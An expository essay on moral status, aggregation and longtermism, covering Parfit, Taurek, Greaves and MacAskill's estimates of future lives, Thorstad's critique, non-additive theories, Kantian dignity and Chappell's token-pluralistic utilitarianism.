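# The moral status of individuals and the value of a civilisation's long-term future

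## The question and the terms it needs

Moral philosophers disagree about how much humanity's long-term future is worth and how far that worth could justify sacrifices by individuals. Much of the modern debate goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit took it as given that these run from best to worst, and asked whether the difference is greater between the first and second or between the second and third. He thought most people would say between the first and second, but he believed the difference between the second and third was "very much greater".

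His reason was the amount of time at stake. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, the five thousand years so far would take up about 0.4 seconds. With eight billion people alive, a 99% war would leave about eighty million, who could in time rebuild. The total war would leave nobody, so the rest of that history would not happen. The comparison assumes that the survivors recover. If they dwindled away instead, both wars would end in human extinction.

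Which step is bigger depends on what one counts as a loss. For someone who counts only deaths, the step from peace to the 99% war is bigger, because that war kills ninety-nine times as many people as the total war adds. To agree with Parfit, one has to think that the absence of later people, or of what they would have done, is itself a loss. He noticed that two very different groups would think so. Classical utilitarians judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, and like the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick they would call the destruction of mankind the greatest conceivable crime because of all the happiness it would prevent. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness. They care about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods" (the sciences, the arts, progress towards a just world), and they expect the highest achievements to come in future centuries. Someone who thinks that nobody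 loses anything by never being born, and who does not rate future achievements above present lives, can accept every date and number in the argument and still disagree with Parfit.

This disagreement depends on three questions. Are persons themselves highly valuable, or only the happiness and achievement in their lives? How do the simple objectives that suit agents relate to the many different things that people value? (An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue objectives, so a company or a ministry can be an agent without being a person.) Can anyone weigh a civilisation's future against an individual at all, or does the attempt misdescribe what individuals are owed? People can easily misunderstand one another on all three questions, because "value" and "matters" each have several meanings.

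### Moral status

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. An animal has moral status, for example, if there is some reason to spare it suffering for its own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else.

The philosopher Frances Kamm develops the idea in steps in her book *Intricate Ethics* (2007), which the essay *moral patients* (2008) quotes at length. She thinks a painting or a tree can count in its own right, because the fact that an act would preserve it can be a reason for the act. But nobody can act for the painting's own sake, because that is possible only for a being with the capacity for sentience or consciousness. (*Moral patients* disagrees with her about where the boundary falls and would give moral standing to living things that feel nothing.) Kamm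 then separates having a duty to do something from having a duty *to someone* to do it. Someone who is owed a duty typically holds a matching right or claim, and whoever breaks the duty wrongs that person as well as acting wrongly. In one of the essay's examples, Gwen promises Sam to water his plants while he is on holiday. If she lets them die, she wrongs Sam. The plants hold no right against her, even though they fare worse than he does.

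Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, calls duties of this kind "directed duties" and concludes that to have moral status is to hold rights. On this account, moral status is what allows someone to be wronged.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their outcomes are, can use the same words and mean less by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for a utilitarian, a being counts morally when its interests enter the calculation of what would be best overall. If the calculation counts the being's pains and pleasures fairly and still goes against it, utilitarians need not accept that it has any further complaint. Non-utilitarians think that the reasons to act for a being's sake come before the calculation and may conflict with its result. A utilitarian could add that we owe it to every being to count its interests properly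 and that we wrong any being we leave out, which weakens the contrast. Even so, that duty would not protect a being from what a fair count recommends.

Many non-utilitarians also believe that some beings have full moral status, the highest level, which creates a very strong presumption against killing them or experimenting on them, even to save several others. They usually base this status on the capacities that make a being a person, such as reason, self-awareness or having ends of its own. Most people also extend full status to infants and to people with severe cognitive impairments. According to the encyclopedia, no existing theory fully explains how these humans can have full status without most animals having it too.

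### Good for someone, and good

Wellbeing is how good a life is for the one who lives it. The report *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* follows a traditional division of theories of wellbeing into three families. Hedonists judge wellbeing by the balance of pleasure and pain, desire theorists by whether people get what they want, and objective list theorists by whether a life contains certain goods, such as friendship or wisdom. These theories can lead to different judgements of the same life. In an example of Parfit's, George Eliot knew that she was a successful novelist but was always dissatisfied with what she had achieved so far. A hedonist has to count the dissatisfaction against her life. A desire theorist asks whether she was fulfilling her strongest desire, and an objective list theorist can count the novels in her favour whatever she felt about them.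 People who hold different theories may therefore want quite different futures, even if they all want as much wellbeing as possible.

On all these theories, wellbeing belongs to somebody. Impersonal value is the goodness of a state of the world, which need not be good for anyone who already exists. Parfit came to think that ethics needs it. He imagined choosing between a safe energy policy and the Risky Policy, which might cause a catastrophe in the further future. A choice on that scale also changes who will be born, so the people killed by the catastrophe would never have existed under the safer policy. If their lives were worth living until then, the Risky Policy was worse for none of them, yet choosing it seems wrong. Parfit concluded that the objection must rest on a principle about the quality and quantity of lives, not about what is good or bad for the particular people affected. He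 admitted that he had not found this principle.

Extinction is the extreme case, because after a war that kills everyone, no later person exists for whom the empty world is worse. Anyone who calls the empty centuries bad, apart from the deaths that began them, is therefore making a claim about impersonal value, whether the missing good is happiness or art.

The value *in* a person's life, which is the wellbeing it contains, is also distinct from the value *of* the person, which they are said to have however well or badly their life goes. The distinction matters for explaining why killing is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thesis, which the philosopher Jeff McMahan has examined, that killing a young adult and killing an old one are equally wrong, other things being equal, although the young one loses far more by dying. If the thesis is right, the wrongness of killing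 does not depend on how much future wellbeing the victim loses, so something else about the victim must explain it. McMahan grants that the thesis faces many challenges.

A strong reason to help a being is also not proof that it has a high moral status, because how much it stands to lose is separate from how much it counts. On some views, there is more reason to save a human being from death than to save a rabbit simply because the human being would lose more by dying. That difference in reasons could exist even if the two had the same moral status.

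Kamm (2005), in *Moral Status and Personal Identity*, links the worth of persons to whether others can replace them. She argues that even when we have reason to protect a being for its own sake, we may sometimes put the good of others ahead of it, but that beings with claims against others are especially resistant to such substitution. By contrast, on the view that only the wellbeing in lives has value, replacing one life with another equally good one leaves the total value unchanged.

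### Adding across people

Aggregation means adding benefits and harms across different people, so that many small ones can outweigh one large one. The philosopher John Taurek gave the best-known case against it in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), adapting an example from Philippa Foot. In it, David needs the whole supply of a life-saving drug to survive, and five other people need only a fifth of it each, so whoever holds the drug can save David or the five but not all six.

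Suppose Anna and Ben have to decide, and they agree on every fact: the drug works, the six are strangers to them, and each of the six wants to live and would lose about as much by dying. Anna says that five deaths are worse than one, so she would give the drug to the five. Ben asks Taurek's question, "Worse for whom?", which *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* (2006) puts at the centre of Taurek's objection. None of the six faces the loss of more than his or her own life, a point philosophers call the separateness of persons. Ben would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance, which Taurek thought was the best way to show equal concern for each.

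More information about the patients or the drug would not settle Anna and Ben's disagreement, because they are comparing different things. Anna compares a world that has lost five people with a world that has lost one. Ben compares David's loss with each of the other losses, one at a time, and finds that none is larger. *Why the numbers should sometimes count* (Sanders, 1988) describes this as the difference between losses *to* persons, which do not sum, and losses *of* persons, which Taurek refused to consider because he thought that doing so treats people like objects. Sanders argues that the numbers are always relevant and may sometimes be decisive.

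Someone can side with Anna on this case without being a consequentialist. Cohen points out in *Don't Count on Taurek* that even many non-consequentialists think denying a duty to save the greater number goes too far. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* defends an intermediate position, on which numbers count but the value of giving everyone an equal chance can sometimes count for more, as it might in a choice between saving a group of 1,000,000 and a group of 1,000,001.

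### Expected value and longtermism

So far the drug has been certain to work. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard tool is expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If an act's possible outcomes have values v₁, v₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, its expected value is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …. Suppose that the drug is sure to save David but has only a 30% chance of working on the five, all together or not at all. Measured in lives, giving it to David has an expected value of 1, and giving it to the five has an expected value of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The calculation favours giving it to the five, although this carries a 70% chance that all six people will die. It also presupposes Anna's position, because valuing the five lives at 5 already means adding across people.

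Longtermism applies this sort of thinking to the whole of the future. In its moderate form, it is the view that influencing the far future for the better is "a key moral priority of our time" (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025, in *Essays on Longtermism*). People who call for long-term planning usually mean decades or perhaps a century, whereas longtermists mean thousands or even millions of years. Two ways to have an effect on that scale are preventing extinction and preventing value lock-in, an event after which one set of values governs a civilisation for an extremely long time or for good.

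Strong longtermism is a bolder view, which Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill define in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) as the claim that nothing about our present acts matters more than their effect on the far future. Thornley's *Summary* of their paper separates an axiological version, about the value of our actions, from a deontic version, about what we should do. Someone can accept the axiological version without the deontic one. For example, they might think that the far future contains most of the value at stake, but that some ways of treating people are forbidden even for its sake. Usage varies, and Greaves and Tarsney call the strong thesis simply "longtermism" in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*.

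Floris sets out the usual argument that people now ought to promote the value of the far future. It has three premises: distant future people matter no less than present people, there will probably be far more of them, and what people do now can affect their lives. He notes that the consequentialist form of the argument yields an undirected duty, which is a duty to do good that we need not owe to anyone in particular. It therefore leaves open whether a generation that ignored the far future would wrong anybody.

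Expected value gives the argument much of its force. If the future would hold ten trillion lives, an act that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth ten million lives in expectation, more than almost any other act. Those who care about Sidgwick's ideal goods would have to replace lives with some other quantity. Ben would object to an earlier step, which treats ten trillion separate lives as a single amount.

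## The view that a civilisation's value is the sum of its lives

People who treat ten trillion lives as a single amount usually assume that the value of a world is the sum of the wellbeing in each life. A life's wellbeing is above zero if the life is worth living and below zero if it is worse than no life at all. This view is total utilitarianism, or totalism when people use it only to rank outcomes and leave open what anyone ought to do.

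On this view, a civilisation has no value beyond the lives of its members. Its libraries, languages and parliaments matter only because of what they do for somebody, and a galaxy full of working machinery but no conscious beings would be worth nothing. The view is individualist because it places all value in particular lives and does not treat humanity as a further beneficiary. It is also aggregative because it adds up the value of those lives. Totalists can therefore answer the complaint that longtermists sacrifice people to an abstraction by saying that they count only individuals and leave none of them out.

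### Equal weight at every date

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, trace total utilitarianism to Francis Hutcheson, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Sidgwick, though they grant that some were less explicit than others. Wilkinson notes in *How to neglect the long term* that Sidgwick also defended impartiality about when people live, as Frank Ramsey and Parfit later did. This impartiality extends the theory to the far future.

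The premise conflicts with economists' practice of giving future goods less weight the later they arrive. This practice makes sense for money, because we expect to be richer in ten years and an extra pound does less for a richer person. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, argue that nothing similar holds for joy or pain. They imagine a choice between saving one person from torture ten years from now and two people from torture a hundred years from now, with no other consequences, and they think we should clearly save the two. If wellbeing itself were discounted at even 1% a year, one life today would count for as much as about 145 lives five centuries from now.

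Schmidt and Barrett (2023) report in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that most philosophers reject discounting wellbeing merely because it lies in the future. One can still discount future wellbeing because the people who would have it may never exist.

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that total utilitarians should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. He gave this priority over settling space quickly because civilisation could last so long. If it could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of its potential value. A rise of one percentage point in the risk of never settling space would reduce expected value by the same amount.

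Greaves and MacAskill applied this line of thought to present decisions in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2021 working paper that later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They claim that in the most important decisions people now face, such as how a society spends money that it could spend on any cause, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which they take to begin about a hundred years from now. They also claim that every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They judge options by their prospects, given what we know when we choose, so both claims could be true even if the chosen project achieved nothing. Their figures assume total utilitarianism, but they argue that the conclusion still holds under several changes to that theory, including giving extra weight to people who are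 badly off.

### How many lives

The argument depends on there being a very large number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill take six scenarios from a study by Toby Newberry. In each, the number of future lives is a guess at how long civilisation will last multiplied by a guess at how many lives each century could support.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
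| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The first row has the most modest assumptions. Mammal species typically last between half a million and six million years, so a million years is a cautious figure for a species that can store food and move between continents. Ten billion lives a century is close to the level at which the United Nations expects the world's population to settle. Greaves and colleagues reach the same 10¹⁴ by assuming only a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years in which the Earth stays habitable, again with ten billion people in each century. Ten million centuries times ten billion lives is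 10¹⁷, and a thousandth of that is 10¹⁴. The same total can therefore describe a likely future of moderate length or a very long future that almost certainly will not happen.

The later rows depend on space settlement, digital minds, or both. Digital minds are conscious computer systems, which could live in places that would kill a human and could get more conscious life out of the same energy. Greaves and MacAskill count such beings as "human" if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. Totalism gives them a reason to, since it attaches value to lives rather than to a species. It also makes the rows that include digital minds depend on whether computers can be conscious. If none can, digital systems could fill the Milky Way without adding any value.

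Large scenarios dominate the expected number of future lives, even at low probabilities. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. But if someone's central guess is ten billion lives a century for a million years, adding a 1% chance of a trillion lives a century for a hundred million years multiplies the expected number by about a hundred. On these grounds, Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴.

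They also test the argument on two lower figures, so that it does not depend entirely on tiny chances of vast populations. The first, 10¹⁸, is based on a one-in-a-billion chance of a biological civilisation across the Solar System and no chance of anything larger. The second, 10¹⁴, excludes digital minds and any population beyond the Earth. Schmidt and Barrett, in a chapter of the same 2025 volume, report 10¹⁴ as the pair's lower bound for an earthbound humanity and a range from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴⁵ for the larger futures, and advise readers to take all such numbers "with a heavy grain of salt".

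### What a small cut in risk is worth

A large future matters to present decisions only if present acts can change it. Most effects fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls about until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is a lasting state of this kind, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve a second time. Survival is another, though less secure. An act that changes the odds of extinction or survival can make a difference for as long as the resulting state lasts.

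They illustrate this with Jason Matheny's estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million.

- The reduction in risk is 1/1,000,000 − 1/2,000,000 = 1/2,000,000.
- With 10¹⁴ expected lives, the gain is 10¹⁴ ÷ 2,000,000 = 50 million lives.
- The cost is $20 billion ÷ 50 million = $400 per life.

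Greaves and MacAskill estimate that saving a life with malaria nets costs about $4,000. Asteroid defence would then do ten times as much good per dollar as the nets, even on the lowest estimate of the future's size.

But the answer depends heavily on the initial risk. In a separate calculation, Greaves and MacAskill estimate the cost of finding the remaining asteroids more than ten kilometres wide, after NASA had already searched over 99% of the sky for them. They assume a one in 150 million chance of a collision this century, a 1% chance that a collision would cause extinction, and a 5% reduction in that danger from preparation. With the same 10¹⁴ lives, $100 saves 0.00003 of a life, so saving one life costs more than $3 million. Malaria nets save 0.025 lives per $100.

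Their other examples also give mixed results on the lowest estimate. Spending on health systems to prevent an extinction-level pandemic yields about 0.02 lives per $100, slightly fewer than the nets. Only work on the risks of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, does clearly better, at 100 lives per $100. That figure relies on the pair's own judgement that $1 billion would avert at least 1% of possible AI catastrophes, and they say that no hard quantitative evidence exists. If the future holds 10¹⁸ lives or more, all three kinds of work do better than the nets. The argument therefore depends heavily on the number of future lives, and people who accept only the earthbound estimate have a much weaker case to act on.

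These claims are also about the value of spending one more dollar at a time when few people fund such projects. Greaves and MacAskill say they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on these projects. Greaves and Tarsney observe that the standard case covers only a small set of risks and choices, so it is not a guide to everything that people do.

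### If the danger never passes

The asteroid calculation assumes that if humanity avoids an asteroid strike this century, it will have the whole expected future. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes assumptions of this kind and argues that longtermists have overestimated the value of reducing existential risk. As Schmidt and Barrett explain the worry, if the risk of extinction is high in every century, humanity will almost certainly die out within a few thousand years, whatever we prevent now.

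In a simple model of the kind Thorstad works with, every century carries the same chance *r* of extinction. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …, which adds up to (1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, that is four centuries. If all of this century's risk were removed and the later risk stayed the same, the expected number would rise to 1/*r*, which is five centuries. The gain is one century whatever the value of *r*, since 1/*r* − (1 − *r*)/*r* = 1. In this model, complete safety for a century is therefore worth one century of lives, which is a large value but not an astronomical one.

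The same model raises the cost of each life added by asteroid defence. With a 20% risk per century and ten billion lives in each, cutting this century's risk by one in two million adds 25,000 expected lives, compared with 50 million in the earlier calculation. Each life then costs $800,000. The model also creates a difficulty for anyone who urges action because the world is very dangerous, because removing a given amount of risk from this century achieves less when every later century is more dangerous.

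Longtermists who want the larger figures have to accept the time of perils hypothesis, which is that if humanity gets through the next century or so, the yearly risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Schmidt and Barrett call this hypothesis controversial. Tyler Cowen thinks the risk will stay high enough that we should mainly consider people in the next few thousand years.

Still, even a small chance that the hypothesis is true can have a large effect. Someone who gives it a 1% chance, and expects 10¹⁴ lives if it is true, should expect asteroid defence to save about 525,000 lives at roughly $38,000 each, which is more than it costs to save a life with malaria nets. If they expect 10¹⁸ lives instead, the same 1% gives five billion expected lives at $4 each. Thorstad's objection is therefore strong against the earthbound version of the case and much weaker against the larger versions,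 although those depend on two improbable conditions both holding. Wilkinson cites Thorstad's arguments against a very large expected population, but finds a counter-argument by Richard Chappell persuasive.

### More lives or better lives

The total is the number of lives multiplied by their average wellbeing. Preventing extinction mainly raises the number. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, an online summary of a chapter in the 2025 volume, lists other ways to do this, such as changing norms about family size or expanding the supply of natural resources. The chapter grants that most good lives lie in the far future, but disputes that preventing extinction is the uniquely cost-effective way to add to them. For a totalist, the choice depends on cost-effectiveness, because on this view saving a life is no better in itself than creating one. Many people reject that equivalence,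 and whether the worth of persons gives any reason to create more of them is a separate dispute.

The other way is to make future lives go better. If 10¹⁴ people will live in any case, raising their average wellbeing by 1% adds as much to the total as a trillion extra people at the original average. Greaves and MacAskill's main example is a ruler or an AI system that takes permanent control of a civilisation. The population might be enormous whether the ruler is good or bad, so almost all the difference in value would come from how well people live. Greaves and colleagues add the example of climate change, which could leave later generations worse off indefinitely.

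This second way also supports longtermism for people who value improving lives but not adding good ones. Someone who thinks extinction would deprive nobody of anything could still want to spare future people a million years of tyranny. Improving future lives also matters to pessimists. If the average future life would be worse than no life at all, more lives would lower the total, and totalists would have to regard extinction as the lesser evil unless they could improve those lives. Greaves and MacAskill assume for their calculations that average wellbeing will be clearly positive.

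### Theories that do not simply add

The force of these numbers seems to come from adding up the value of each life. Tarsney and Thomas call a theory additive if each life contributes its own amount to the value of the world, regardless of who else exists. Total utilitarianism is additive, and so is prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Average utilitarianism is not additive, because it judges a world by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so what one more life contributes depends on how well everyone else's life goes.

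In one example, ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 1. We can either raise all of them to 2 or create new people at 1.5. Totalists will create the new people if there are enough of them. Averagists will always help the existing people, because no number of new people at 1.5 can bring the average above 1.5. Averagists therefore see no special value in an astronomically large population.

That changes once other lives are in the average. Tarsney and Thomas use the term "background population" for everyone whose life is the same whatever we choose, which could include people long dead, animals, and beings on other planets. Suppose the background consists of *N* individuals with average wellbeing *b*, and we add *n* people at wellbeing *w*. The old average is *b*. The new one is (*Nb* + *nw*)/(*N* + *n*). Subtracting one from the other gives the change:

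*n*(*w* − *b*)/(*N* + *n*)

When *N* is much larger than *n*, the denominator hardly depends on *n*, so the change is almost proportional to *n*(*w* − *b*). The averagist then ranks acts much as a critical-level utilitarian would. Critical-level utilitarianism scores each life by how far it rises above a critical level, here *b*, and adds up the scores.

Consider again the ten billion existing people and the trillion possible newcomers, who would have wellbeing 1.5. If no one else exists, helping the existing people raises the average by 1, and creating the newcomers raises it by a little under 0.5. If there are also 10¹⁵ background individuals at wellbeing 1, helping the existing people raises the overall average by about 0.00001, and creating the newcomers raises it by about 0.0005. An averagist would therefore prefer to help the existing people in the first case, but in the second would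 value creating the newcomers about fifty times as much as helping the existing people.

Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for other theories. Variable value views, on which each extra life adds less as the population grows, come to agree with the same critical-level theory. Several egalitarian views come to agree with a form of prioritarianism. They think the real background is at least substantially larger than the present human population, since the Earth has held trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects at any time in recent history. They conclude that the arguments from the size of the future may succeed in practice even if value is not additive.

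The agreement is limited, however, because averagism caps the value that newcomers can add and totalism does not. If the newcomers greatly outnumber the background population, the averagist formula levels off at *w* − *b*, and further millions make almost no difference. In the example, even an unlimited number of newcomers could be worth only about 50,000 times as much to an averagist as helping the ten billion.

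The critical level can also produce odd results. If most of the background is wild animals with miserable lives, *b* could be below zero, and adding people whose lives are slightly less miserable would count as an improvement. If the background is better off than future people will be, adding good human lives counts as making things worse. A large background therefore makes averagists sensitive to scale but does not guarantee that they will favour humanity's survival.

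Some theories escape the result. One version of averagism counts only future people, which leaves the dead out of the average, and Tarsney and Thomas accept that this version is a challenge for them. An egalitarian theory, geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism, gives each better-off person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person just below. With a large background population, it ranks a tiny benefit to someone badly off above an astronomical benefit to someone slightly better off. The main proofs also assume finite populations, and they describe a population only by how many individuals live at each level of wellbeing. They therefore do not cover theories on which it matters who the individuals are, what we owe them, or whether people have worth beyond their level of wellbeing.

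## The view that each person has a worth that does not add up

Totalists, averagists and prioritarians all judge a world by how well off the people in it are. A rival tradition begins with the worth of the people themselves. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant described an ideal community of rational beings who live under laws they give themselves, and wrote that everything in it has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, and a dignity if it is above all price and has no equivalent. On Kant's account, skill and hard work have a market price because they serve people's needs, and wit has another kind of price because people enjoy it. Only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity.

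### Price and dignity

A price is a rate of exchange, which is why things with a price add up. If a chair is worth £50, two such chairs are worth £100, and an owner who sells them for £100 is no worse off. Persons are different if they have no equivalents. Suppose a rescuer can save some of three people, Amir, Beth and Carl. We can write each result as a list, with a 1 for each person who lives and a 0 for each person who dies:

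- Saving Amir alone gives (1, 0, 0).
- Saving Amir and Beth gives (1, 1, 0).
- Saving Carl alone gives (0, 0, 1).

Saving Amir and Beth is better than saving Amir alone, and we can see this without adding up anyone's worth, because Beth gains and nobody loses. It is harder to compare saving Amir and Beth with saving Carl, because each result is better for someone and worse for someone else. To rank these two results by their value, the rescuer must decide how much one person's life is worth relative to another's. If all three have equally good futures, a totalist values their lives equally and concludes that saving two is better than saving one. Someone who thinks that persons have no equivalents will not assign relative values, so for them Amir and Beth do not have twice Carl's worth, or any other multiple of it.

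Taurek relied on the same distinction when he refused to add up losses. In a passage quoted in *Incomparable Numbers*, he explains that he would save five objects instead of one because the five together are worth five times as much to him. But when people are in danger, he cares because he knows each of them is "terribly concerned" about what happens to him or her, and he does not think of each as having some amount of objective value.

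Philosophers disagree about why persons should have no rate of exchange. David Velleman thinks that comparing them is possible but mistaken, because the right way to appreciate a person is to consider him or her alone. Walden (2023), in *Great Beyond All Comparison*, defends a different view, which is that comparison is impossible because each person has infinite worth. His proof that this worth is infinite has two premises:

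- No possible thing is worth more than a person.
- For any finite amount of value, there could be a thing worth more than that amount.

If a person's worth were finite, there could be a thing worth more than the person, which contradicts the first premise. Walden supports that premise by arguing that things get their value from their relation to persons. A muffin, for example, cannot be worth more than the pleasure and nutrition it provides. He supports the other premise partly by imagining a painting enjoyed by so many people that their total enjoyment exceeds any chosen amount. Opponents of aggregation could hardly accept adding up different people's enjoyment in this way, but he also argues from the case of a single imaginary woman who values tea more and more without limit.

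Infinite worth would explain why two people do not have more worth than one, since doubling an infinite cardinal number gives the same number. But it would also mean that a billion deaths destroy no more worth than one, so it would be hard to say why a war that kills 99% of humanity is so much worse than a single murder. And if we put infinite worth into an expected value calculation, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving somebody has infinite value.

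Some Kantians want to avoid these results. *A Theory of Human Dignity* (2021) separates dignity from any economic value, but still claims that saving two persons is twice as good as saving one. It compares this to the arithmetic of infinite cardinals, which is a poor model because doubling an infinite cardinal leaves it unchanged. But the claim does not need that comparison. If a person has no equivalent, nothing can make up for losing them, but two such losses could still be worse than one.

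Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, avoids these difficulties about quantity by denying that dignity is a value. He reads Kant as thinking that good things are states to bring about, such as someone's happiness. A person, by contrast, is a being who already exists and whom we have to respect. Dignity is the status of being owed this respect. Two persons have the same status, much as two voters do, and it makes no sense to ask how much of it they have in total.

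Bader also explains that if Kantians treat dignity as a value, making it infinite stops us from trading a person for mere things but not from trading one person for several others, because all people have the same kind of value. He quotes Robert Nozick's remark that, on that view, Kant would have told us to minimise the use of people simply as means. Kant in fact told each of us never to use anyone merely as a means, even to prevent others from using more people that way.

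This view helps to explain why a surgeon may not kill one patient for organs that would save five. It is less helpful when a rescuer must choose between saving one person and saving several, because he uses nobody either way. According to the Bahá'í Chair's *Kant and Dignity in Modern Debates*, a summary of work by the philosopher Samuel Kerstein, a traditional Kantian cannot say that several lives are more valuable than one. Kerstein therefore treats the worth of persons as higher than any other but still comparable. In *Saving Lives and Respecting Persons*, Bognar and Kerstein argue that both the traditional Kantian account and an account based on equal worth give implausible results when a rescuer must choose between one person and many, or between a young person and an old one. A defender of incomparable worth could still justify saving the larger group on other grounds, such as a contractualist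 rule for comparing individual claims, but that rule would need a basis other than dignity.

### The distinction between persons

Kant's idea that nothing can take a person's place reappears in two famous criticisms of utilitarianism from the 1970s. Both start from the view, which almost everyone accepts, that harms and benefits can be weighed against each other within a single life. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* gives the example of visiting the dentist, which is prudent because a little pain now prevents more pain later. Utilitarians also weigh harms and benefits across different people's lives in this way. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that this treats a whole society as if it were one person deciding how to arrange a life. He concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

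Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that society consists only of different individuals with their own lives. People who defend a sacrifice for the good of society write as if it were a single being accepting a loss for its own later benefit. But in his view, when we use one person to help others, only those others benefit.

Like Nozick, totalists do not treat society as an extra beneficiary, so his argument also needs a moral premise. Pain at the dentist's is acceptable partly because the patient also gets the benefit. When the benefit goes to someone else, the person harmed gets nothing in return. Totalists reply that a benefit can outweigh a harm without compensating the person harmed. Their opponents think we sometimes owe that person a justification that does not depend on other people's gains.

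This disagreement does not depend on how many people benefit. If people today gave up a tenth of their income for the far future, they would receive no compensation, whether a thousand people benefited or 10¹⁴. But most vaccination programmes and most taxes also burden some people for the sake of others, so separateness cannot rule out every uncompensated burden. Rawls used separateness to argue for principles of justice that give priority to the worst-off members of society, while Nozick used it to argue for rights that limit what anyone may do to anyone else, including through redistributive taxation.

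Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that the unity of a single life is less deep than we tend to believe, because it consists only in connections such as memory and intention. If he is right, the boundaries between lives may matter less too, and adding benefits and harms across people looks more like adding them across times in one life. But someone could accept his view of personal identity and instead become more doubtful about burdening a person's distant future self.

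### People as containers

Critics of utilitarianism also object that it treats people as mere containers for something valuable. Tom Regan, a philosopher who defended animal rights, said that utilitarians see individuals as cups holding sweet and bitter liquids, where only the liquids have value. Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, used a similar image in *Practical Ethics*. On the view he describes, it does not matter if a receptacle breaks, as long as its contents can be moved to another without spilling.

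In a simple case, Maria is happy and has forty good years ahead of her, which we can count as 40 units of wellbeing. She dies painlessly in her sleep and nobody grieves for her. Because of her death, a child called Leo comes into existence, and his whole life contains 40 units. The change in total wellbeing is −40 + 40 = 0, so a totalist who counts only happiness has no reason to prefer either outcome. If Leo's life contained 41 units, the totalist would consider the exchange an improvement.

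Most people think something has gone wrong here, and they can still accept that Leo's life is worth living. Maria had a life and lost it, whereas Leo would have lost nothing if he had never existed. The objection is that the calculation includes how much wellbeing there is but not the fact that a particular person has died.

Singer argued that beings who are aware of themselves over time and want to go on living are not mere receptacles, because death frustrates their preferences. He thought it might be acceptable to kill and replace animals that are conscious but lack this awareness. That would matter for farming, because a farmer who kills one contented animal often replaces it with another.

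### Chappell's reply

Richard Yetter Chappell thinks that utilitarians can answer these objections without changing their views about how we should act. In *Value Receptacles* (2015), he begins with the objection about replacement, and suggests that death is bad partly because it interrupts people's plans and projects, not only because it prevents future happiness. If we count the interruption of Maria's plans as a loss of 10 units, replacing her with an equally happy Leo makes the world worse by 10 units.

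This deals with the case as it stands, but Leo would then need only 51 units for the exchange to be an improvement. Maria would still have what Kant calls a price, though a higher one. *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (2008) describes a proposal by the philosopher G. A. Cohen that has a similar limitation. Cohen thought that we should cherish valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something better, but only within limits.

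Chappell then distinguishes two views of why happiness matters. If Bob is in agony, a "utility fundamentalist" wants to relieve his pain to reduce the amount of pain in the world, whereas a welfarist wants to relieve it because it is bad for Bob. If they came to believe that some pain was good for him in itself, only the fundamentalist would still want to remove it for its own sake. Chappell agrees that fundamentalists treat people as containers, and he recommends that utilitarians be welfarists.

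But even a welfarist might treat people as interchangeable. Chappell imagines Connie the Consequentialist, who has enough antivenom for one of two poisoned people. Saving either would add the same amount to the total, so she feels indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks Connie is making a deep moral mistake. Connie's only ultimate desire is for as much total wellbeing as possible, and she cares about each person only as a way to satisfy it.

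Chappell proposes that Connie should instead have a separate desire for each person's wellbeing. He calls this token-pluralistic utilitarianism, because each person's wellbeing is a distinct thing with final value, even though all are of the same type. Connie would then feel torn, since whichever person she saved, something she cared about for its own sake would be lost. Chappell contrasts this with choosing between a massage for the left foot and one for the right. If both would be equally pleasant, indifference is the right response, because both serve the same end.

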